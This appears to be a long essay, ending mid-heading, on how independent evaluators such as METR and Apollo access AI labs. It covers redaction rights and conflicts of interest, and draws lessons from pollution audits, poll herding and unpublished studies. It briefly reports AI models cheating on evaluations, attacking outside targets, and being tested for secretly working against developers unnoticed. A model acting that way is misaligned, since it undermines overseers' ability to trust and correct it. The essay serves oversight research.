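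In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and they have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain categories of sensitive information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

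The right to criticize redactions publicly is valuable because readers can't judge a redaction without seeing what was removed. If METR writes that Anthropic removed something without a good reason, Anthropic loses trust even though the text stays hidden. This works only if METR is willing to object, and METR has acknowledged that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions in its earlier project.

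Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

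METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right fully, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to hide. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day under the same right, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

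The broader right may be left over from an earlier agreement, since METR started work on August 12, a month before Amodei's promise. Even so, narrower categories might not have kept much of the evidence public. METR had studied benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company, and Anthropic lists computing and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. Competitors want to know how fast a leading lab is improving and why, so any agreement that protects commercial secrets will allow heavy redactions in a report on that subject.

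The redactions mainly kept readers from forming their own judgment of the evidence, which might have differed from METR's. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgments like METR's. The redactions did leave in some embarrassing material. Brinsa recounts that METR was able to reveal the more hesitant private wording behind Anthropic's public claim of "not yet by a factor of 2".

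### The review that Anthropic left alone

Anthropic had not altered METR's October 2026 review of its misalignment section, even though the criticism was much harsher than anything in the November assessment. The reviewers thought the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

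The review also shows how an evaluator can help readers without publishing secret evidence. The reviewers didn't print the withheld examples, but they did disclose that the examples had lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Without the review, a careful outsider would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have known it.

Anthropic removed nothing from the harsher review, where it had a veto, but removed a great deal from the milder assessment. This fits its explanation that it was protecting commercial secrets better than it fits an attempt to silence criticism. However, Anthropic had just promised more outside scrutiny and would have looked terrible if it had censored a damning review in the same month, so the pattern doesn't prove its explanation. The pattern still suggests that a report's subject can affect what readers see as much as the formal terms do.

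### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise on September 12. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the research group Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The assessors have less access than employees and get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

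Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six people from Apollo are spending four months at OpenAI to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They will publish two reports, each listing the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

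This is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, which specified no grounds for approval or refusal. It will still be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model nearly always also contains confidential information. OpenAI could remove a sentence partly because it is unfavourable and cite only confidentiality.

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It is sensible to check casual remarks before publishing them, since they may be wrong, but a conversation is often the only way to learn that a test was dropped or that a team disagreed about a result. If an engineer mentions that colleagues ran a sabotage test three times and kept the last run, and no log of the other runs exists, Apollo can't establish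 this itself, and OpenAI can decline to attest to it. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. That puts some pressure on OpenAI, because readers will know that something is missing.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI limited the scope to that run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Choosing the largest run is a better rule than letting staff pick one they expect to go well.

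Goodfire's role is less like an outside check, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, though it may receive another offer.

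The main publication terms compare as follows.

| Agreement | What the lab can block or remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Everything | Nothing, without permission |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Any publication, by withholding approval | The excerpts grant no right to comment |
| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Non-public information; a company can also leave silently | METR notes redactions it considers highly relevant |
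| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
| METR's access at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Certain sensitive categories | Also whether a redaction was justified |
| Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | How the gaps affect its conclusions |

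### Access, money and social ties

An evaluator with full publication rights may still hold back if it depends on the lab in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. The essay responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which the company can withdraw.

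The essay also argues that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also far smaller than Anthropic, which employs thousands of people. Gyges puts METR at about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models.

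METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges argues are worth millions of dollars. It also has an indirect link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Gyges writes that Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR grew, and more recently funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone understood that this money would go to METR, but admits this can't be proved.

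METR answers some of these points on its website. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. It can't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, and it lists a wide range of other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. These rules deal with direct payments fairly well, but they don't cover money from people who own shares in a lab without working there, which is the indirect link that Gyges describes.

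The free tokens are only partly a concern, because nobody can test a model without using it, and tokens spent on an evaluation are closer to access than to a gift. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and if a lab cut it off, it would have to buy tokens or do less of that work. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether METR meets the second condition depends on how much of its other work could continue without the tokens, and its website doesn't give a figure.

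Evaluators who accept payment have a financial conflict of interest. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. This policy removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract, and a lab can choose someone else without giving a reason.

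METR's published work is the best evidence against the claim that Anthropic has captured it. METR said in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate, called the company's case on misalignment far from adequate in October, and wrote in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. A friendly reviewer could have avoided making these criticisms. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating each time. It may have agreed because the ratings were right, but a friendly reviewer would also find it easier to criticise Anthropic's argument than to reject its conclusion.

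METR's staff may let small things go to please a lab, as they described in their report on the four companies, but they probably don't make things up. One reader commented under that report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was true when evaluations were a voluntary extra, but it may be less true now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly promised embedded evaluators, since either would have to explain why an evaluator had left. Still, Gyges is right that a lab that throws its evaluators out mainly risks embarrassment, and no agreement described so far gives an evaluator a right to stay.

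Even a fearless evaluator can find only so much with a small staff. A team of two and a half can't watch thousands of people, so it has to rely on interviews, data the company compiles for it, and good guesses about where to look. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What happened when pollution auditors changed paymasters

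In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. They ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where large industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

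The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once.

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, without telling the auditors which ones.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly for accuracy.

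Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, fine dust from chimneys. The independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the false reports were largely due to the arrangement rather than a shortage of honest auditors. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

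The central fund would be the easiest arrangement for AI evaluation to adopt. Labs could pay into it according to their size, and someone other than the labs could choose and pay the evaluators. The fund could also collect tokens from labs, so that METR's general research wouldn't depend on good relations with any one lab. The fund would help evaluators that accept fees more than it would help METR, which already refuses fees.

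Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could all measure dust. AI has only a handful of evaluators, and they have different specialities, so a lottery between a biology group and a hacking group would be useless. Labs would also want to check the security of anyone who might see an unreleased model, which would let them exclude a critic. A fund could still choose among the few groups qualified for each subject, which would at least stop the lab from picking its favourite.

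Repeat measurements might work even better for AI evaluations than they did in Gujarat. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a model's weights stay the same if the lab keeps the exact version, so a second team can run the same test many times and compare the distributions. The second team would need to repeat only a few of the tests. If an evaluator had shaded 5 of its 20 results and the second team repeated 4 tests chosen at random, it would have a 72% chance of picking at least one shaded result (1 − (15 × 14 × 13 × 12)/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17)). Whether it then detected the shading would depend on how noisy the test was.

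The experiment is less helpful on the problems that evaluators have reported. Gujarat's auditors recorded false numbers, which repeat measurements can expose. METR has described redactions, omitted claims and a silent exit, and repeating a test doesn't show what was cut from a report. The regulator also had a clear legal limit for dust, whereas people still disagree about which score makes a model dangerous.

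Gujarat's plants couldn't opt out of audits, and the regulator could punish them. That is the largest difference from today's agreements between labs and evaluators, which are voluntary. The auditors also reported to the regulator, so a plant couldn't withhold a bad reading from the regulator by calling it confidential. An AI evaluator could similarly send its complete findings to a public body that can keep secrets, and publish a redacted version. This could protect the lab's secrets from competitors without hiding evidence from the officials responsible for acting on it.

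## How pollsters hide outlying polls, and whether evaluators could do the same

Gujarat's auditors skewed their readings to please the plants that paid them. People who measure things may also skew their results toward their peers' results, even when no client asks them to. Election pollsters are the best-studied example. Many firms poll the same race in the same week and publish their sample sizes, so a statistician can calculate how much their results should differ by chance and check whether they do.

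Pollsters call it herding when a firm adjusts or withholds a result to keep it close to other polls. The simplest way is to leave an outlying poll unpublished, and the other main way is to change the weights. No poll reaches a perfect cross-section of voters, so pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the electorate they expect. According to NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024), these decisions can move a result by up to 8 points, even if all of them are reasonable. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024), a post on an election blog, gives the example of a pollster who assumes that women will make up 54% of voters, up from 52% last time, because abortion is on their minds. A team that dislikes its result can easily convince itself that a change like that is justified.

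Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, add a third method, interviewing more people when the first results look wrong, which is close to re-running a test until the result looks normal. They also point out that herding can be unconscious. A pollster may drift towards its own earlier polls, the average of everyone's polls, or a tie, which is the safest answer because nobody can later say the firm picked the wrong winner.

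### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

The standard explanation comes from Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), which argues that managers who care about their reputations may rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* sets out the key assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth and so tend to make the same mistakes, while the errors of less able managers are unrelated.

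An example with invented numbers applies the model to two pollsters. Each is equally likely to be good or bad, and neither knows which it is. A good pollster's data indicate the right winner 80% of the time, and a bad pollster's only 50%. If both pollsters are good, their data always indicate the same winner, right or wrong. After the election, clients judge how likely the second pollster is to be good.

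| The second pollster was | Chance that it is good |
| --- | --- |
| right, and so was the first | 65% |
| right alone | 53% |
| wrong, and so was the first | 46% |
| wrong alone | 13% |

The last figure is low because two good pollsters never disagree. The second pollster is wrong alone in 18.75% of all cases, but is both good and wrong alone in only 2.5%. A second pollster who was wrong alone therefore has a 2.5/18.75, or 13%, chance of being good.

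Suppose the second pollster's data contradict the first's published result. The two results cancel out, so either candidate is equally likely to win. If the second pollster publishes its own result, its reputation will end up at 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. If it copies the first, the average is about 56%. Clients may eventually realise that it is copying. They will then learn nothing from its agreement, and its reputation will return to 50%, which is still better than 33%.

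In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding in this model doesn't require good managers to make the same mistakes, except in degenerate cases. A pollster who wants to look competent will publish whatever result is most likely to turn out right, and other pollsters' results are good evidence of what that is. Herding can therefore occur even if clients aren't especially harsh on pollsters who are wrong alone.

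### Counting the missing outliers

If a race is even and every respondent picks one of two sides, the lead in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of 1/√*n*, or about 3.5 points with 800 respondents. Only 52% of honestly reported polls of that size should show a lead within 2.5 points of the true one. If the share is much higher, something other than simple random sampling is affecting the results.

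Just before the 2024 American presidential election, Nate Silver, who runs an election forecast called Silver Bulletin, examined 249 October polls from the seven closest states. He found that 193 of them, or 78%, put Kamala Harris and Donald Trump within 2.5 points of each other. Given the polls' sample sizes, he expected 55% to be that close if every state was exactly tied, and he put the odds of so many close polls at 1 in 9.5 trillion. Hot Air (2024), a conservative blog, quotes his calculation at length. In Wisconsin, 33 of 36 polls were within 2.5 points. One British firm polled all seven states and gave each candidate between 47% and 48% in every one.

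The assumption of an exact tie favored the pollsters, because a real lead in any state would have put more polls outside the range.

NBC10 Boston reported a similar test of 321 polls in the same states, with an average sample size of 863. Even if every race was tied, about 32 of the polls should have shown a lead of more than 5 points, but only 9 did. Exact ties made up 21% of the polls, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Leads of 1 point or less made up 39%, compared with an expected 32%. That is well short of the doubling the article claims, so the shortage of large leads and the excess of exact ties are better evidence.

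Odds of 1 in 9.5 trillion rule out the theory that the polls were independent and varied only as simple random samples do. But neither test shows why the polls were so close together, or that anyone copied or hid a result.

### The innocent explanation

Many pollsters now weight their samples by how people say they voted last time, which also brings results closer together. Most people stick with the same party, so much of the random variation between polls comes from reaching too many of one party's past voters, which weighting corrects.

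If the electorate is split evenly between the two parties' past voters, and a share *r* of each group votes the same way again, weighting by past vote multiplies the standard error of the lead by √(1 − (2*r* − 1)²). When *r* is 90%, the standard error for 800 respondents falls from 3.5 points to 2.1, and 76% of honest polls are within 2.5 points of the true lead, almost the same as the 78% that Silver found. When *r* is 95%, about 90% of honest polls are within that range.

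This best case for the pollsters assumes that all of them weighted by past vote, that people remember correctly how they voted, and that no other weight adds noise. In practice the reduction would be smaller. But the calculation shows that an ordinary statistical method could explain most of a pattern that looked like a trillion-to-one coincidence.

Princeton Election Consortium's *Herding, or judgment?* argues that people often mistake reweighting for herding, and NBC10 Boston also thought weighting was the likelier explanation. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found no evidence that firms had adjusted their results to match competitors, and concluded that political weighting had probably narrowed the spread of the polls. The association represents the industry and several task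 force members work for polling firms, so they had a stake in the findings, but they also had respondent-level data from some pollsters, which Silver's test did not use. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* (2025) still blamed herding for part of the clustering, and said that pollsters had become more reluctant to publish outliers.

Both explanations may be partly right, and innocent clustering is risky too. Pollsters who all weight to the last election share an assumption about who will vote, and if that assumption is wrong, their polls will all miss in the same direction. Pasek and colleagues found that most surveys in 2024 assumed an electorate much like that of 2020, and that this caused a moderate share of the remaining error. Polls in the final two weeks overestimated the Democrats by 2.7 points on average.

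### The poll that Survation didn't publish

Before the British election of May 7, 2015, the nine final polls from British Polling Council firms ranged from a 2-point Labour lead to a 1-point Conservative lead. The Conservatives won by 6.6 points.

One of those firms, Survation, had a much more accurate poll that it didn't publish. The day before the election, it interviewed 1,045 people by phone, reading out the candidates in ballot-paper order. The poll put the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, almost exactly the election result. Survation instead published its online poll, which had the parties tied at 31%. Its founder, Damian Lyons Lowe, held the phone poll back because it was so far out of line with all other polls, including Survation's own. After the election, Lyons Lowe (2015) said the company would treat this kind of phone poll as its "Gold Standard" from then on.

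It was reasonable to suspect a fluke. In a tied race, about one in 50 polls with a sample of that size would show a lead of 6 points or more for either side, and the inquiry counted 91 polls in the campaign. But a pollster can still publish a suspected fluke with a warning. Including the phone poll would have raised the average Conservative lead only from 0.1 points to 0.7, which would still have been badly wrong, but it would have shown readers that a comfortable Conservative win was possible.

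Survation's case is the clearest of its kind because the pollster admitted it. The inquiry had more trouble showing that the industry had herded. If the nine final polls had been simple random samples, the standard deviation of their leads should have been about 1.8 points, but it was about 1.1. Random samples would agree that closely by chance in roughly one election in 15. That is mildly suspicious, but nine polls provide far less evidence than Silver's 249.

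Matt Singh, a blogger who had predicted the polling error, also used random sampling as his baseline and found no evidence of herding. Sturgis and colleagues thought this was the wrong baseline because British pollsters weighted by past vote or party loyalty. They ran three tests of their own.

- They compared the spread of the polls early in the campaign with the spread at the end, allowing for larger samples. The variance fell by half, but there were so few polls that chance could easily explain a change of this size (*p* = 0.27).
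- Five of the nine firms had changed their methods during the campaign. The inquiry took the raw data from the final polls and recalculated them with each firm's earlier method. This increased the spread by less than 10%, when it would have had to double to match the early polls.
- They applied one common set of weights to every firm's data. The results then ranged from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative lead, a much wider spread than the firms had published. But the firms had been using their own weights since before the campaign, so this doesn't explain why the polls converged during it.

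The inquiry concluded that herding may have contributed to the agreement among the polls. It thought any herding probably resulted from each firm trying to get its best estimate, and that collusion or malpractice was unlikely. It blamed the polling error mainly on samples with too many Labour supporters. It also recommended that firms register each poll before interviewing anyone, which would have left a record of Survation's phone poll even if the company had withheld the figures.

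### Australia's matching errors

Australian pollsters had a similar failure in 2019. All the final polls had Labor ahead of the governing Coalition, with between 51% and 52% of the vote split between the two. The Coalition won with 51.5%, almost the reverse of the polls, according to an account in The Conversation by the chair of the industry's inquiry.

Australian pollsters can adjust an extra assumption. Because voters rank the candidates, pollsters have to estimate how supporters of small parties will choose between the two large ones. Armarium Interreta (2021), a blog on Australian elections, points out that a pollster with an implausible result can choose from many legitimate assumptions, and that when pollsters do this regularly, polls end up closer together than they would by chance.

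Research Live's *‘Unrepresentative’ samples led to Australian polling ‘failure', finds inquiry* (2020) reported that the Australian inquiry called the result a polling failure and blamed unrepresentative samples. The inquiry had to draw much of its evidence from sparse public information. The British inquiry could test specific ways of herding because all nine firms handed over their raw data. Bonham (2022), in *Federal Election 2022*, says the 2019 failure led to a large increase in transparency, including a new Australian Polling Council, although some pollsters did not join.

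Polls continued to cluster despite more openness. Goot's *The polls* describes a later Australian election in which all ten national polls erred in the Coalition's favour and again varied little. He lists herding as one possible explanation, alongside shared survey errors and a shared belief that a cost-of-living crisis would help the Coalition.

### What happened to Ann Selzer

Ann Selzer, who polled Iowa for the *Des Moines Register*, was known for publishing outliers that turned out to be right. Three days before the 2024 election, she published a poll that had Harris ahead in Iowa by 3 points. Trump won the state by 13. An error of 16 points is more than four standard errors for a sample of about 800, so chance alone can't explain it. Her sample must have been unrepresentative in some way that her weighting didn't correct.

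Selzer called it the biggest miss of her career. She then published her questionnaire, her weighted and unweighted responses and her theories about what had gone wrong, according to *Trump v. Selzer* by FIRE, the free speech group that defended her in court. Trump sued her, her company, the newspaper and its owner for consumer fraud. At a hearing in July 2026, his lawyer admitted having no evidence of fraud but argued that the case should go ahead, News From The States (2026) reported. A judge dismissed the case that September because the US Constitution protects political speech, according to Fischer's *Judge tosses Trump's lawsuit against Des Moines Register* (2026). Trump's lawyers say they will appeal.

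The court vindicated her, but only after nearly two years. Most of the industry had also overestimated the Democrats in 2024, but no firm attracted attention for being off by 3 points like everybody else. Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts this pattern. Other pollsters probably learned from the difference in treatment that publishing an outlier is dangerous, although her error was also far larger than theirs.

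A long record can limit the damage from one bad poll. Silver Bulletin's ratings go back to 1998, so Selzer's firm still got a B+ in 2025. But emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters* argues that Silver spent 16 years training pollsters to herd. A firm that knows it will be graded on accuracy has a reason to stay near the polling average, even if the grader wants more outliers.

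### Why an average needs its outliers

Most outliers are wrong, so a pollster that drops one usually makes its own record look better, but this damages the polling average. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel, and they can't cancel if pollsters publish only the errors that point towards the expected result.

Suppose everyone expects a tie, but one candidate is really 4 points ahead. Each pollster interviews 800 people and withholds any result that shows a lead of more than 5 points for either side. They withhold about 39% of the polls, nearly all of them good for the leading candidate. The published polls average 1.9 points, less than half the true lead, and commissioning more polls under the same rule won't correct this. The withheld polls average 7.3 points, which is even further from the truth, but all the polls together average the true lead of 4.

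If the race really is tied, the same rule removes 16% of the polls, and the average stays correct. Herding therefore distorts the average only when the consensus is wrong, which is when people most need accurate polls.

Copying also makes an average look more certain than it is. Twenty independent polls of 800 people give an average lead with a standard error of 0.8 points. If ten of them copy the other ten, the standard error rises to 1.1, but anyone who treats them all as independent will still calculate 0.8. Sturgis and colleagues thought this false confidence was the main effect of herding. Commentators in 2015 took the agreement between firms as a sign that the evidence was strong, so the result shocked them.

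### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI evaluators could herd in either of the main ways, by leaving out a result or by changing how they score it. A lab may also keep a result out itself if it has the right to approve publications or redact evidence. Evaluators have more freedom in scoring than pollsters do. Weighting can move a poll by up to 8 points, whereas METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

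But evaluators often have no comparable results from other evaluators to herd towards. Dozens of pollsters ask the same question about the same race, while Apollo, SecureBio and METR mostly measure different things, so one evaluator usually can't use another's result to predict its own. An evaluator's results are more likely to drift towards the lab's own score, the long-term trend or the evaluator's previous results. Sturgis and colleagues also count a pollster's drift towards its own past polls as herding. This kind is harder to detect because there is no cluster of similar results to count.

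Pollsters would face different incentives if no election revealed who was right. In the example with two pollsters, one that was certain of its outlying result would publish it, because clients would think it more likely to be good if it was right alone (53%) than if it was wrong along with the other pollster (46%). If clients never learn who was right, they can judge the second pollster only by whether it agreed with the first. The chance that it is good is then 60% if it agreed and 33% if it didn't, so even a pollster that knows it is right does better by copying. AI evaluators are closer to this second situation. Outsiders can check some capability results once a model is on sale, but they may never learn how often a model used only inside a lab would have deceived its developers. On the other hand, an evaluator that raises a false alarm may never be publicly humiliated as Selzer was.

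Election results also force the polling industry to examine itself. The British and Australian inquiries both followed obvious polling failures, and the British one was announced little more than twelve hours after voting ended. In AI, only a serious incident would force a similar inquiry, and a model wrongly judged safe might never cause such an incident.

A test for herding doesn't need to know the truth, however. Silver ran his before the election. To run one on AI evaluators, a researcher would need:

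- results from several evaluators who measured the same ability or behaviour in exactly the same version of a model
- the number of runs behind each result and how closely the runs were correlated, to calculate how much the results should differ by chance
- every result the evaluators got, including those they didn't publish
- stored transcripts and the original scoring rules, so that someone could rescore the final results by the rules in force at the start, as the British inquiry did with weights
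- the date on which each evaluator first saw the lab's score or another evaluator's.

Even then, a single model wouldn't provide enough data. If herding halved the variance of the results, and the researcher knew exactly how large the variance should have been, a standard test on four evaluators' results would detect the herding only about 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 evaluators, or four evaluators who had each tested the same ten models. No group of evaluators works that way today. The last item on the list may be more useful, because a lab could show its score to some evaluators, chosen at random, and not to others. If those who had seen the score reported results closer to the lab's, a researcher could attribute the difference to their having seen it, because weighting or similar methods would affect both groups equally.

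No direct evidence of herding among AI evaluators has emerged. No evaluator is known to have admitted dropping a result because it disagreed with everyone else's, as Survation did with its phone poll. Evaluators have published conflicting results in several cases. METR and Anthropic published very different scores for the same model on a research benchmark, and the AI Security Institute reported that Astra attacked outside targets, although it had never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's own test. These tests differed, so the disagreements don't rule out herding in other cases.

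Agreement between two estimates is harder to interpret when one was made with knowledge of the other. METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research came out close to the company's private estimate, which METR had already read. METR also had its own benchmark evidence, and both estimates may be right, but together they are weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

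## Unpublished studies, and what preregistration changed

Statisticians can tell that outlying polls are missing because dozens of firms poll the same race. Most scientific studies have no similar studies to compare them with, so outsiders don't notice when one goes unpublished. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have measured how many go unpublished in the few cases where someone kept a full list of the studies that were started. They have also spent more than two decades trying to fix the problem, with mixed results.

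### The file-drawer effect

The file-drawer effect is the distortion of a published record when studies with unwelcome or null results (ones that don't support the hypothesis) stay unpublished. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who gave the effect its name, described an extreme case in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), in which journals print only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in file drawers at the lab. Every published finding would then be false, even if every researcher had been honest.

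Milder selection also does a lot of damage. Suppose that a chatbot really raises novices' scores on a biology test by 10 points. Each study of this has a standard error of 5, so about two thirds of the results fall between 5 and 15, and developers publish only the results below 10. The published results are then the lower half of a bell curve, and their average is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors below the middle:

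10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6

Readers will think that the chatbot adds 6 points instead of 10, and, as with the withheld polls, more studies won't correct this error. Someone who averages ten of the published studies and assumes that there are no others will report 6 points, give or take 3, a range that excludes the true answer. The published results also vary too little, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 5. Larger studies do help, because with four times as many participants the standard error falls to 2.5 and the published average rises to 8.

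Rosenthal tried to calculate how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a published finding. Let *z* be a study's effect divided by its standard error. Taken together, *k* published studies have a combined score of Σ*z*/√*k*, and the finding is significant if that is above 1.645. Adding *X* hidden studies whose effects average zero leaves the sum unchanged but increases the number of studies, so the finding survives until

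*X* = (Σ*z*/1.645)² − *k*

Ten published studies with a *z* of 2 each would remain significant when combined with up to about 138 hidden studies, if the hidden ones average zero. If there is no real effect and journals have already taken the luckiest 5% of studies, the hidden ones will average slightly less than zero, and about 59 of them are enough to make the combined result non-significant. The formula also doesn't estimate how many studies are hidden.

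### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

A company seeking approval for a drug must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures, so the FDA knows how many the company has run. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

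| The FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The articles covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, looked successful. The FDA judged only 51% of all the trials successful. The articles exaggerated the drugs' average benefit by 32%, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

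The 11 failures published as successes are harder to detect than the 22 missing trials, because a reader who searches for them will find an article. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* (2018) covers the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones, and explains how failures came to be presented as successes. Reports of ten negative trials left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Reports of five more gave the main result correctly but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. A hurried reader would have recognised only 10 of the 52 negative or questionable trials as such.

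The problem extends beyond psychiatry. *Reporting bias in medical research* (2010) collected examples from 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments, though these examples can't show how common the problem is. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies hadn't submitted the failed trials for publication or journals had rejected them.

### Who leaves the results in the drawer

In the social sciences, researchers themselves are mostly responsible for studies going unpublished. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 experiments from TESS, a US government-funded programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. TESS reviews proposals and has accepted fewer than a quarter in recent years. It requires enough participants to detect an effect, and one survey firm did nearly all the fieldwork. The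 unpublished experiments were therefore probably about as well designed as the published ones.

About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. More than half of the null results they did write up were published, and Franco and colleagues found no significant link between the strength of written-up results and publication.

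Franco and colleagues asked researchers why they had stopped work on their studies, and 26 of those with null results replied in detail. Fifteen thought that a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, based on smaller and less representative samples. This is the same practice as re-running a safety test until it gives the desired answer, although these two researchers wanted a positive result.

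The 26 who replied may not be typical, and Franco and colleagues had to rely on researchers' own descriptions of their results because it was often hard to tell which analysis those researchers had originally planned. But the finding is relevant to AI labs, where a result can be lost because a busy employee never writes it up, even if no manager decides to withhold it and a whistleblower would have nothing to report.

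### Trial registers and the 2007 law

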